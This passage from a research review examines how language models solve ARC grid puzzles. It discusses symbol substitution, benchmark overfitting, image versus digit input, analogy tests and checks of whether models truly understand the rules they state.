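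The method is not well suited to finding shortcuts. Mondorf and colleagues averaged each task's state over eight sets of demonstrations to make it more stable. An unintended rule often depends on an accident in one set, such as the digits being in ascending order, and averaging would tend to remove any trace of it. They also recorded the states before the model began its written reasoning, so it had not yet tried out and rejected any rules.

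The model may not even use the same rule throughout a task. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten test grids on 93.2 percent of tasks but all ten on only 23.2 percent. Some of these failures are probably mistakes in drawing a grid, and others may come from a partial rule that works on only some grids. Giving a model more examples excludes more alternatives to the designer's rule. VARC, which was trained from scratch on the new tasks, solved all ten test grids on 2 percent of tasks when it had three examples per task and on 58.3 percent when it had 24.

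Mondorf and colleagues call their evidence on internal states correlational, because they haven't shown that the model relies on these patterns when it answers. They suggest pushing the model's internal state for a task towards another cluster, say from "recolour" to "remove", and checking whether the model then removes the objects.

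## What happens when the symbols are changed

Researchers can also test which rule a model uses by changing the puzzle. If they rewrite an ARC task without altering its intended rule, a solver that uses that rule should do equally well on the new version, while one that relied on an accidental feature of the old version may fail. This test doesn't require researchers to elicit or judge an explanation from the model.

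### Why the symbols shouldn't matter

The digits in an ARC grid are only labels for colours. Suppose we replace each digit with a different symbol, in the same way throughout a task, and call the replacement σ. Let *S*(*D*, *t*) be the grid that a solver produces from the demonstrations *D* and the test input *t*. If the solver treats the digits purely as labels, then

*S*(σ*D*, σ*t*) = σ*S*(*D*, *t*)

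Replacing a puzzle's symbols and then solving it gives the same grid as solving the puzzle and then replacing the symbols in the answer. This holds even if the rule names a colour, because the symbols in the demonstrations change too. If & stands for red and @ for green, "turn red cells green" becomes "turn & into @", which is no harder to infer. Models' answers vary from run to run, so researchers compare accuracy over many tasks.

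Rules that treat digits as quantities fail when other symbols replace the digits. In the middle-colour task, the row 2 5 8 might become & % ~. A solver looking for the middle finds % as easily as it found 5. Claude's rule was to take the second smallest of the rarest values, but these symbols have no sizes. A program could still sort them by the numeric codes computers use for characters, but the order would be % & ~, and the rule would wrongly return &.

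### GPT-5.2 with symbols

Beger and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a reasoning model from late 2025. They had noticed how often models exploited the digits on ConceptARC, and suspected that models had overfitted to the usual encoding, meaning that they had adapted to details of it that don't carry over to other formats. They used the public evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, kept ARC Prize's prompt, and made these replacements:

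```
digit    0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
symbol   !  ?  &  @  #  %  $  ^  ~  /
```

They ran each version twice, at medium reasoning effort:

| Test set | Run | Digits | Symbols | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | First | 77.2% | 63.2% | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Second | 80.8% | 67.1% | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | First | 22.5% | 16.8% | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Second | 23.5% | 13.5% | 10.0 |

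Chance is very unlikely to explain the drop on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Two runs with the same encoding differed by less than four points, while changing the encoding lowered the score by about 14. Scores also fell both times on ARC-AGI-2, but that set has only 120 tasks and the drops amount to about seven and twelve of them, so the size of the effect is much less certain.

GPT-5.2 scored well above the average person on the ARC-AGI-1 set when the puzzles were encoded with digits, but about the same when they were encoded with symbols. Beger and colleagues put the average person's score at 64 percent. People worked from pictures, so neither encoding affected them. Whether the model beats the average person on this set therefore depends on a choice of labels that has nothing to do with the puzzles.

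GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 accuracy when symbols replaced the digits, so most of its correct grids can't have depended on digit values. Some could still have come from other unintended rules, such as those based on density, which work equally well with symbols.

Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to training on ARC tasks and suggest that numerical shortcuts may also contribute. They call the experiment preliminary, and it tested one model at one effort level with one set of symbols. They report only how many grids were correct, so the results don't show whether GPT-5.2 found the intended rules less often with symbols.

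### Whether digit shortcuts could explain the drop

Digit shortcuts exist, but they would have to be very common to explain the whole 14-point drop. GPT-5.2 would have to use them to solve at least 14 percent of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, then fail nearly all of those tasks when the shortcuts were no longer available. On ConceptARC, o3 paired a correct grid with an unintended rule of any kind on about 16 percent of items, and rules that compare digits were only one of several types.

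A model may also do better without a shortcut. When o3 gave an unintended rule, its grid was correct only about 55 percent of the time, so a model that can no longer sort colours by digit may improve by finding the intended rule instead. This comparison is loose, because ARC-AGI-1 is harder than ConceptARC and GPT-5.2 may behave differently from o3, but it suggests that digit shortcuts are at most part of the explanation.

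### Familiarity with ARC's format

Training on ARC data could help a model in two ways. It might remember particular tasks, since the public evaluation tasks and their solutions have been online for years. A familiar task may be harder to recognise once its text has changed completely. Or the model might have had a lot of practice with small grids of digits, which would help even on tasks it had never seen.

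The best evidence that a leading model has learned the format comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. While verifying its score, ARC Prize found this in the model's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." In ARC's colour code, 3 is green and 6 is magenta, but according to *ARC Prize 2025*, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colours, and the model received only arrays of integers. The code probably didn't come from another common convention. In the standard colour code for text terminals, for example, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan.

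ARC Prize concluded that ARC data is well represented in the model. This is a reasonable inference, but a model could also learn the colour code from papers, blog posts and software about ARC, without training on many tasks. The conclusion also doesn't imply that the model had seen the tasks it was solving, which came from a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

In the excerpt, Gemini translates 3 into "green" and then describes a magenta square on a green background. It is treating the digit as a label, as the designers intended, so this is not an example of a digit shortcut. Familiarity with ARC may therefore have made Gemini's reasoning more like a person's, at least in its vocabulary. If GPT-5.2 makes the same translation, replacing the digits with symbols would remove a useful aid but no shortcut. No published evidence shows that it does, and the excerpt is a single example from a different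 company's model.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on its third benchmark, describes how familiarity could raise scores even on unpublished tasks. A developer can ask a model to invent ARC-style tasks, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of tasks. If the unpublished test tasks resemble the public ones closely enough, the model will have practised something similar to most of them and will have much less to work out.

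ARC Prize, which runs the tests, believes that something like this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. In its review of the 2025 competition, it said that it could not tell whether this was incidental or intentional, and that it was "not precisely sure" how much it helped (ARC Prize, 2025). It therefore agrees with Beger and colleagues that models are overfitted to the tests, though neither has measured how much overfitting contributes to the scores. OpenAI and Google don't appear to have responded publicly. For future tests, *ARC-AGI-3* recommends unpublished tasks that differ in kind from anything available for training.

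### Symbols that are harder to handle

GPT-5.2 might also have found the right rule as often as before but had more trouble reading and writing the grids. Language models process text as tokens, chunks of one or more characters. If neighbouring cells share a token, the model has to identify the individual cells before it can compare them.

*Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025) describes an ARC solver built on language models. Ordinary tokenisation merges some runs of two or three digits but not others, so the solver uses a representation that prevents such merges. *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025) found that small changes in layout can have large and inconsistent effects. When the researchers removed the spaces between letters in a grid, models did significantly better on one task but worse on another that required them to search the grid for words. Without spaces, the tokeniser grouped the letters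 into small chunks that often didn't match the words.

It is unclear whether GPT-5.2's tokeniser merged any of the symbols. Even if each symbol is a separate token, punctuation marks have other uses that might interfere. In code, # often starts a comment and / separates the parts of a file path. The change also removed a useful cue. ARC uses 0 for the black background, and programmers commonly use 0 for an empty cell, but an exclamation mark doesn't suggest emptiness. People get the same cue from the picture, where black looks like empty space.

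The format can also affect which rules a model generates. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) built a solver on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 that attempts each task as text, images and code, because the different forms lead the models to different groups of answers. Some of the tasks that GPT-5.2 solved with digits but not with symbols may therefore be ones where the digits happened to suggest the right idea. This would show that the model is less robust, but it is a milder problem than relying on the numerical order of colours.

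### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Changing digits to symbols alters several things at once. More selective changes would affect some of the proposed causes and leave others alone:

| Experiment | If digit shortcuts caused the drop | If memory of published tasks caused it | If awkward or unfamiliar symbols caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the digits among themselves, in the same way throughout a task | Little change on average | Accuracy falls | Little change |
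| Recolour only the test input so that a digit rule gives the wrong grid | Accuracy falls | Accuracy may fall | Little change |
| Compare digits and symbols on new, unpublished tasks | Symbols do worse | Little difference | Symbols do worse |
| Compare digits and symbols after telling the model the rule | Little difference | Little difference | Symbols do worse |

The first experiment, exchanging the digits, is the easiest, but it is a poor test for digit shortcuts because it destroys some numerical coincidences and creates others. If about half of two-demonstration tasks allow a rule based on which digit is larger, as we estimated earlier, about half will still allow one after the exchange. The experiment is better at detecting whether a model has memorized the tasks, because the text of each task changes while the digits remain familiar. 0 is best left unchanged so that the background stays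 the same.

The second experiment tests directly for digit shortcuts. In the task where an out-of-place colour has to extend upwards, that colour could keep the higher digit in every demonstration but have the lower digit in the test grid. A model that had learned "extend the larger digit" would then produce a wrong grid that researchers could predict. This works only for tasks whose rule doesn't depend on a specific colour, because otherwise recolouring the test input would change the puzzle.

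Neither of these would distinguish symbols that are awkward for the tokeniser from symbols that the model has had less training with. Testing several sets of labels, such as letters, colour names and punctuation marks, would help. If tokenisation is the cause, the drop in performance should depend heavily on the set. If the model lacks training with anything but digits, the drop should be about the same for all the non-digit sets.

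### Other changes that keep the rule

People who build ARC solvers assume that recolouring preserves a puzzle's rule. The small recursive networks described in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* train on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. Each copy swaps the colours at random and rotates or reflects the grid in one of eight ways. When the network answers an altered puzzle, a program reverses the changes to recover the answer to the original. A rule such as "extend the larger digit" will fit some copies and fail on others, so this training discourages shortcuts based on digits.

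A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret after rotation than after recolouring, because rotation can change the concept a puzzle tests. Turning the top-and-bottom task on its side, for example, leaves a well-formed puzzle but changes its rule to "remove the leftmost and rightmost shapes". A solver that understood "top" but not "left" would fail the rotated puzzle even if it had solved the original without a shortcut.

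For many rules, grid size should matter as little as colour. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained three small open models on puzzles from generators, programs that each produce many versions of one ARC-style task. In one experiment, they used 50 training puzzles from each of 123 generators. They trained the models on small grids and tested them on large ones, or the reverse, and compared their accuracy with that of models trained and tested on the same range of sizes. Accuracy fell sharply when the size changed, even though the models had trained on the same rules.

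This is good evidence that these models had learned something narrower than the rule, but it has the same weakness as the symbol test. A larger grid is a longer text, so a model that has learned the rule can still make mistakes in tracking positions. The models are also far smaller than GPT-5.2, with about 2 to 14 billion parameters. Nishat and colleagues left changes other than grid size to future work, though their generators can also vary colours.

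### The dispute over altered alphabets

Researchers had already argued about the same kind of experiment with letter-string analogies, puzzles that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed in the 1980s. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people answer ijl, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 solved such puzzles about as well as people.

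GPT-3 had seen the ordinary alphabet many times, so it might have been continuing familiar sequences instead of applying the idea of "the next one". To test this, Hodel and West (*Response*, 2023) gave GPT-3 and people puzzles that used the alphabet in a random order. They also increased the step from one letter to two, to make it harder to solve the puzzles by copying a familiar run of letters.

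Suppose a made-up alphabet begins k d q m a t r e. If kdq changes to kdm, then mat changes to mar, because r comes right after t. With steps of two, kqa changes to kqr, and dmt changes to dme. The idea is the same as before, but the solver has to look up the order instead of remembering it.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) extended the test to alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place and to alphabets made of symbols. It compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 136 people. People did significantly better than any of the models, and even small changes to the alphabet lowered the models' accuracy. Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models understood the new alphabets, for instance by asking which letter came after a given one. If a model passes this check but fails the analogy, misunderstanding the alphabet's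 order can't explain the failure.

In their reply to the critics, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb and colleagues argued that the altered puzzles tested a different skill. Solving them requires converting each letter to its position in the new alphabet, which takes precise counting, and language models of the time counted badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it did roughly as well as people. Without code, it did about as badly as in the critics' tests. GPT-4 used the code only to find the letters' positions, so it still had to work out the analogy on its own.

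This is strong evidence that GPT-4's failures didn't come from an inability to see the relation between the strings. But besides counting, the code turned the letters into numbers, so kqa became 1, 3, 5 and kqr became 1, 3, 7. Ordinary numbers are as familiar to a language model as the normal alphabet. The result therefore fits both Webb's view that GPT-4 could reason by analogy but not count, and the view that it could reason by analogy only in familiar material. To distinguish between these views, researchers would need to help GPT-4 find the next letter in the new alphabet without turning the letters into numbers.

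The counting argument doesn't apply directly to ARC, because ARC's symbols have no order. An altered alphabet gives the solver a new order to keep track of, whereas changing ARC's symbols should make the puzzle no harder. Researchers could still help a model with a secondary skill and see whether its failures disappear. For example, a model with Python could convert the symbols back to digits in a line of code. If GPT-5.2 then recovered its full accuracy, that would show it could still find the rules, but only after converting the puzzle back to a familiar format, so the same two interpretations would remain open.

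The letter-string results are now mainly of historical interest, since they concern models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2023. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still cites them as evidence about language models, without results from newer ones. The closest thing to an update is GPT-5.2's score of about two-thirds on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles written in unfamiliar symbols. GPT-4o had solved only about 15 percent of the easier ConceptARC puzzles, even with ordinary digits. Newer models clearly do much better with unfamiliar symbols than GPT-4 did, though GPT-5.2 still lost accuracy when the symbols changed.

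A symbol test would be particularly informative for a model such as Claude Opus 5. It solves almost all of ARC-AGI-1 in the standard digit encoding, so nearly every task it failed with symbols would be one it could solve with digits.

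## Puzzles shown as images

Puzzles with symbols in place of digits are still text, whereas people solve the same puzzles as coloured pictures. When Beger and colleagues gave models the ConceptARC puzzles as pictures, accuracy fell sharply. Without Python, o3 fell from 77.1 percent with digits to 5.6 percent with images, Claude Sonnet 4 from 60.2 to 5.2 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 66.0 to 4.2 percent. The rules the models wrote suggest that they were better at the picture puzzles than these accuracies indicate.

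### More intended rules than correct grids

Each model received one image with the demonstrations and another with the test grid, and returned a rule and an output grid written in digits. The team labelled the rules as it had for the digit puzzles. With Python available, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid:

| Puzzles as images, with Python | o3 | Claude | Gemini |
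|---|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 40.0% | 14.4% | 23.5% |
| Correct grid | 29.2% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | 10.8 (6.2 to 15.5) | 7.5 (4.3 to 10.7) | 17.7 (14.0 to 21.4) |
| Items with an intended rule but a wrong grid (arithmetic) | 94 | 50 | 91 |
| Items with a correct grid but no intended rule (arithmetic) | 42 | 14 | 6 |

The researchers checked the differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the last two rows. If the two kinds of mismatch were equally common, the probability of such an uneven split would be less than one in 100,000 for each model. The test treats all 480 items as independent, but the three test grids of a task share their demonstrations, so the true probabilities are probably somewhat higher. The gaps look large enough to remain significant even so.

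For o3, this reverses the pattern with digits, where correct grids outnumbered intended rules.

Images also made the rule harder to find. The share of items for which the model stated the intended rule fell by 17 points for o3, 22 for Gemini and 43 for Claude. Even if every intended rule Claude stated counted as a correct answer, it would score only 14 percent. For o3 and Gemini, images caused a bigger drop in how often they produced the correct grid after stating the intended rule. When o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was correct 96 percent of the time with digits and 51 percent with images. Gemini went from 95 to 19 percent (arithmetic).

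### Where solutions break down

A model given a puzzle as an image has to count the rows and columns, locate the objects, find the rule, apply it, convert each colour to a digit and write out every row. People in the ConceptARC study drew their answers in colour in an editor, so they did not have to convert colours to digits.

Beger and colleagues found that models had trouble with the size of the grid. A model that reads a 12-column grid as having 11 columns will give a wrong answer even if it has found the right rule. Models also put objects slightly out of place and confused the digits that stand for colours. The prompt listed the ten colours in order and gave an example in which blue was 1 and yellow was 4, so the model had to count along the list to find the other digits. A counting error makes the whole answer wrong but has nothing to do with abstraction.

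Small errors matter more in large grids. If a model gets each cell right 99 percent of the time, and errors are independent, it gets a five-cell answer right 95 percent of the time and a 20-by-20 grid right about 2 percent of the time. Real errors aren't independent, since one misjudged width can shift everything, but exact-match scoring still makes long answers much harder to get right. Layout made no difference here, although Claude lost many points to it with digits. Most wrong answers were properly formed grids with the wrong contents.

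The team also counted visual errors, which are wrong answers that seemed to result at least partly from the model misreading the picture. Excluding malformed grids and unclear rules, the rate was 49.1 percent for o3, 59.7 percent for Claude and 77.3 percent for Gemini. This works out to roughly 70, 65 and 80 percent of their wrong grids. These figures depend on judgements about what caused each error, so they are less reliable than the accuracy figures.

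Misreading a grid can also lead a model to state the wrong rule. Raters labelled 69 percent of Claude's rules and 68 percent of Gemini's as incorrect when the puzzles were shown as images, compared with 21 and 31 percent when they were given as digits. Some of these incorrect rules may accurately describe the grids as the model misread them, but the published labels don't distinguish them from bad inferences.

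### What Python changes

Python raised o3's image accuracy from 5.6 to 29.2 percent at medium effort. The rule labels give an idea of which step it helped with (item counts by arithmetic from the published percentages):

| o3 with images, out of 480 items | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 32 | 152 |
| Medium effort | 27 | 146 |
| Low effort, Python | 87 | 181 |
| Medium effort, Python | 140 | 192 |

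At medium effort, o3 produced five times as many correct grids with Python as without it, but only about a third more intended rules. Python therefore seems to have helped mostly with reading and writing grids. Beger and colleagues think o3 probably used computer-vision libraries, which are ready-made programs for analysing images. These can find the boundaries between cells, sample each cell's colour and output an array of digits, which turns the picture back into the usual text puzzle. If this conversion had always worked, the score should have been about 75 percent, so o3 must often have failed at it or not tried it.

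A larger reasoning budget helped o3 only when it had Python, and o3 then used the extra budget mainly to run more code. Python also helped OpenAI's smaller o4-mini a lot, raising its score from 8.1 to 25.0 percent, while Claude and Gemini each gained less than two points.

The runs without Python better measure what o3 could get from the picture itself. In those runs, o3 stated the intended rule on 30 percent of items but produced the correct grid on less than 6 percent, a much wider gap than in the headline comparison.

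### The same failure with digits

On digit puzzles, too, models sometimes state an intended rule but produce the wrong grid. Claude did this most often, stating an intended rule for 29.6 percent of its wrong grids. Layout explains only some of those cases.

Large outputs may well be a cause of models' errors, since when puzzles are given as digits, models do much better on "count", which has short answers, than on "clean up". The contrast is similar with images, where o3 trailed people by 66 points on "clean up" and by 8 on "count".

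But Beger and colleagues rank "clean up" as the fourth easiest concept with images, when it should be among the hardest if long outputs were the main problem. The gap between models and people is so wide partly because people find "clean up" the easiest concept of all. Both comparisons are weak evidence, since Gemini solved only three of the concept's 30 grids when they were shown as images.

Better evidence comes from the new tasks that Mondorf and colleagues generated for the same 16 concepts. The answer to an original "count" task is usually a small bar on its own, but in the new tasks the solver has to draw the bar or stripes over the input grid. "Count" became the hardest concept for Qwen3.5-27B, at 33.3 percent, while "clean up" was close to the model's average. Mondorf and colleagues suggest this may be because the output is more complex or because the format is rarer in training data.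 Either way, a score for "count" depends a good deal on how the solver has to show the number.

### Separating perception from reasoning

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the much broader argument that the gap between people and models on ARC-style puzzles comes mainly from perception, and that the puzzles have been a poor test of reasoning.

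The puzzles came from three sets. Mini-ARC has smaller grids and simpler rules than ARC. In ACRE, six demonstrations show which objects make a panel light up, and the solver predicts what new combinations will do. Bongard-LOGO shows two groups of line drawings, and the solver has to find the concept that only one group's drawings share and sort new drawings by it.

In the ordinary one-stage test, a model saw all the images and answered. In the two-stage test, it first described each image separately, so that the descriptions couldn't contain hints from comparing images. It then answered using both the descriptions and the images. Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on samples of 50 tasks (100 for Bongard-LOGO) and attributed each failure to perception or reasoning.

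| | Accuracy, one stage | Accuracy, two stages | Perception errors in sample | Reasoning errors in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (GPT-4o) | 8.05% | 20.13% | 39, then 24 | 5, then 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO (GPT-4o) | 62% | 73% | 32, then 13 | 6, then 14 |
| ACRE (LLaVA-1.5) | 22% | 34.5% | 32, then 25 | 6, then 7 |

They also tested LLaVA-1.5, a weak open model, on ACRE using descriptions written by GPT-4o. It scored 82.5 percent, not far below the 93 percent that GPT-4o scored alone. So with good descriptions, the weak model could do most of the reasoning that ACRE requires.

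The experiment is good evidence that these models often fail because they misread pictures, but it doesn't show that their reasoning was sound. Wang and colleagues assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a task with both kinds of error counted only as a perception error. When the descriptions removed some of the perception errors, reasoning errors more than doubled on Mini-ARC and Bongard-LOGO. Many of those reasoning errors had presumably been there already, in tasks counted as perception errors.

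Researchers also differ on what counts as perception. The prompts told the model to describe pictures in terms that come naturally to people, such as objects, colours and shapes. But dividing a grid into objects is part of ARC's core knowledge, and Beger and colleagues would treat a failure to do it as a failure of abstraction, while Wang and colleagues treat it as a failure of perception. To some extent, the two groups are giving different names to the same weakness.

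The claim about ARC itself is the weakest part of Wang and colleagues' argument. They say that most leading models are tested on these puzzles in versions that can process images, but nearly all published ARC scores come from puzzles given as grids of digits. Misread images can't explain low scores on those, and GPT-4o also did badly on ConceptARC with digits. They could reply that a string of digits also hides the objects, and they do point out that people find ARC much harder in that form, but that would use "perception" in a much broader sense. The two models they tested are also old, and neither reasons at length before answering.

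Bongard problems, the older puzzles on which Bongard-LOGO is based, each test one concept, such as "large versus small", and exist only as pictures. According to Beger and colleagues, several studies have found that models do poorly on them mainly because of problems with vision. Results from the Bongard-LOGO sample fit this finding in the one-stage test, but with descriptions the two kinds of error were about equal.

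### Finding the rule in pictures and applying it in digits

If models miss details in images and shapes in digits, they might do best with both formats. Zhang, Zang and colleagues tested this in *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025), using the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They split each task into two steps, writing the rule and applying it. They compared formats for the first step while always applying the rule in digits, and compared formats for the second step using only rules written from images.

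| Accuracy | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only, no separate rule | 8.25% | 35.0% | 42.25% |
| Rule from digits, applied in digits | 10.5% | 35.25% | 42.5% |
| Rule from images, applied in digits | 13.5% | 38.75% | 45.5% |
| Rule from images, applied in images | 6.25% | 23.75% | 25.0% |

Writing the rule from images raised scores by about three points. Applying it in images lowered them by 14 points on average, and by more than 20 for o4-mini. The drop is far too large to be chance. The gain is only 12 to 14 tasks, about as much as GPT-5.2's score varied between runs on the same tasks, though all three models improved.

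In the examples that Zhang and colleagues print, the format changed the kind of rule the models wrote. On one task, GPT-4o wrote from digits that the solver should pick the most frequent number, and from images that it should keep the large connected blocks of colour. On another, Gemini's rule from digits involved checking each cell's eight neighbours, while its rule from images depended on whether a black path ran between two grey squares or around the outside. These differences resemble those between models' and people's rules on ConceptARC, which supports the suspicion that digits encourage rules about cells. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the examples to make this point and didn't count how often the format changed the rule in this way.

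Zhang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Beger and colleagues, whose models found the intended rule less often from images. The second step probably explains much of the difference. In that step, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the demonstrations again, in digits, and presented the earlier rule as a possibility to check and replace if it was wrong. A slightly garbled rule from an image could therefore still be a useful hint. In the ConceptARC study, a model given images could check its rule against digits only if it used Python to extract the grid.

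Images also helped o4-mini check its answers. Its accuracy rose from 42.25 to 43.25 percent when it reviewed its answers as text for up to three rounds, and to 44.75 percent when it reviewed them as images. Accuracy reached 46.75 percent when it used images both to find the rule and to check the answer.

### Image input in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the ConceptARC image test with 2026 models, and the evidence from other tests of these models is mixed.

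Land found that the best format for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles depends on the task. On one task, whose rule resembles a magnifying glass, his solver succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts with images, 1 of 8 with text and 0 of 11 with code. It solved another task, which involves following a boundary, only with code.

In the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, images no longer seem to be a handicap. *VISTA* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, using software that let it re-examine earlier frames, got a perfect score on the 25 public games. Images did about as well as text, with fewer actions and far fewer tokens. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) still attributes most of the moves that models waste in these games to misperception. In its perception test, raw text grids with tables of coordinates earned 3 of 28 points, while a picture of the layout plus a few spatial relations computed by a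 program earned 25.

Models do much worse on harder visual tests. *ActiveVision*, the test in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), has 85 items that require careful scanning or tracing. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6 percent and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5 percent, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. One task is to count connected regions, which is similar to counting the objects in an ARC grid. Four of the six models got none of that task's five items right, and the other two got one each.

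Sometimes, though, the bottleneck is reasoning rather than perception. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) showed models one picture of an invented creature and several of creatures that were not of its kind. The models had to work out whether shape, texture or pattern defined the kind. To locate the difficulty, the researchers compared accuracy when a model was given the true rule, the true features of every picture, or only the features it had identified itself. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost 22 points of accuracy when it had to infer the rule from correct features, and another 6 when it had to rely on its own reading of the features. The largest InternVL3.5 model lost 4 and 28 points, respectively.

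They didn't run this comparison on the strongest models, but another of their results is relevant to whether models use the intended concepts. GPT-6.1 Terra scored 71 percent when it had to find the relevant kind of feature without help, and 89 percent when the prompt listed shape, texture and pattern and specified that only one was decisive (chance is 50 percent). Gemini 4 Argon improved from 75 to 90 percent. Even current models lose a fair amount of accuracy when they aren't told which ideas the designer had in mind.

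### Whether a correct rule with a wrong grid shows competence

Beger and colleagues conclude that image accuracy can underestimate competence. Whether it does depends on how much credit a written rule deserves when the grid is wrong. If success requires both the intended rule and the correct grid, o3 succeeded on about 20 percent of the image items, Gemini on 5 percent and Claude on 4 percent (calculated). If the intended rule alone is enough, the figures are 40, 24 and 14 percent.

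There is a good case for applying the lenient standard to o3. When puzzles were given as digits, o3 nearly always drew the correct grid once it had stated the intended rule, so it evidently can apply such rules. The puzzles whose rules it found from images may be easier than average, but that would make its failures to apply those rules more surprising. Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. With rules written from images, o4-mini solved 45.5 percent of tasks when it applied the rules in digits and 25.0 percent when it applied them in images. The rules were the same, so they can't explain the lower score. But the model could also replace a bad rule, so some of the 45.5 percent may reflect rules it found only after seeing the digits.

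For Claude the case is weaker, because it often failed to carry out intended rules even with digits.

A model can also produce a good description without fully understanding the puzzle. It could write "remove the noise" about any grid with scattered cells without having worked out which cells are noise, and a rater who knows the intended rule may fill in what the description leaves out. The ConceptARC puzzles have also been public since 2023, so a model may have seen similar descriptions.

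The wrong grids could help settle this. In the made-up puzzle from the first section, the solver removes the top and bottom shapes and keeps the blue one in the middle. If a model states that rule and draws the blue shape correctly in a grid that is one column too narrow, it has applied the concept but misjudged the width. If it states the rule but removes the blue shape and keeps the red one, the stated rule didn't guide its drawing. Both count as an intended rule with a wrong grid, and o3 had 94 such cases. The visual-error label helps separate the two kinds, but the paper doesn't report how many there were of each.

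A cleaner experiment would have the model write a rule from images, then give it that rule and the test grid in digits, without the demonstrations. The model couldn't infer a new rule, and it would have no picture to misread. If it failed, researchers could give it the designer's wording to find out whether its rule had been too vague or it couldn't follow the rule. Success would still show only that the model can apply the rule to the test grid. A person who has grasped "remove the top and bottom shapes" can also recognise a grid pair that breaks the rule, or make up a new pair that follows it.

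## Asking for the same rule in other ways

Someone who knows what a haiku is can usually define it, tell one from another kind of poem, write one, and fix one that has an extra syllable. Standard ARC scoring tests only one such use of a rule, producing the correct output grid. If a model can't do the others, its correct grid is weaker evidence that it understands the rule.

### Potemkin understanding

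*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a few exam questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a few well-chosen questions will expose it.

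They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each definition or example as valid or invalid. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and *F*ₕ the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if

*f* in *F*ₕ, and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, together imply *f* = *f*\*

A keystone rules out every misunderstanding that humans have, but it may not rule out others. A model could therefore answer every question in *S* correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages. Claude's "second smallest of the rarest values" rule is a good example from ARC, because nobody looking at a coloured picture would think of it.

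*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested whether seven models could use concepts they could define. The models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then classified examples, wrote new ones under given constraints, and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The definitions were correct 94.2 percent of the time. On concepts they had defined correctly, the models still got about 28 percent of classifications wrong, and 40 percent of both the new examples and the edits. (The paper gives the classification figure as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate, so that guessing scores 1.) GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

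The study did not measure a human error rate to compare with these figures. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, although its author doubts that people would fail as often as the models did. The objection is weaker for ARC, where the solver must work out the rule of an unfamiliar puzzle and has no definition to memorise.

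Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write an example and then judge it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgment was inconsistent with its example about 32 percent of the time, compared with less than 2 percent for the reasoning model o3-mini. Results for older models may therefore be weak evidence about the reasoning models that now do well on ARC.

### Generators and verifiers

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapts the idea to the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. It has five tests for each task, which two kinds of program score automatically. A generator makes new valid grid pairs for the task, and a verifier computes the right output for any input.

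The generators came from an existing collection called ARC-GEN. Beger and colleagues adjusted 110 of them so that they could reproduce the original grids. Most of the verifiers came from the RE-ARC collection and from a competition to write the shortest program for each task. The team accepted a verifier only if it was right on the original grids, on about 250 stored pairs, and on 50 newly generated pairs. No existing verifier passed for six tasks, so the team wrote verifiers for them.

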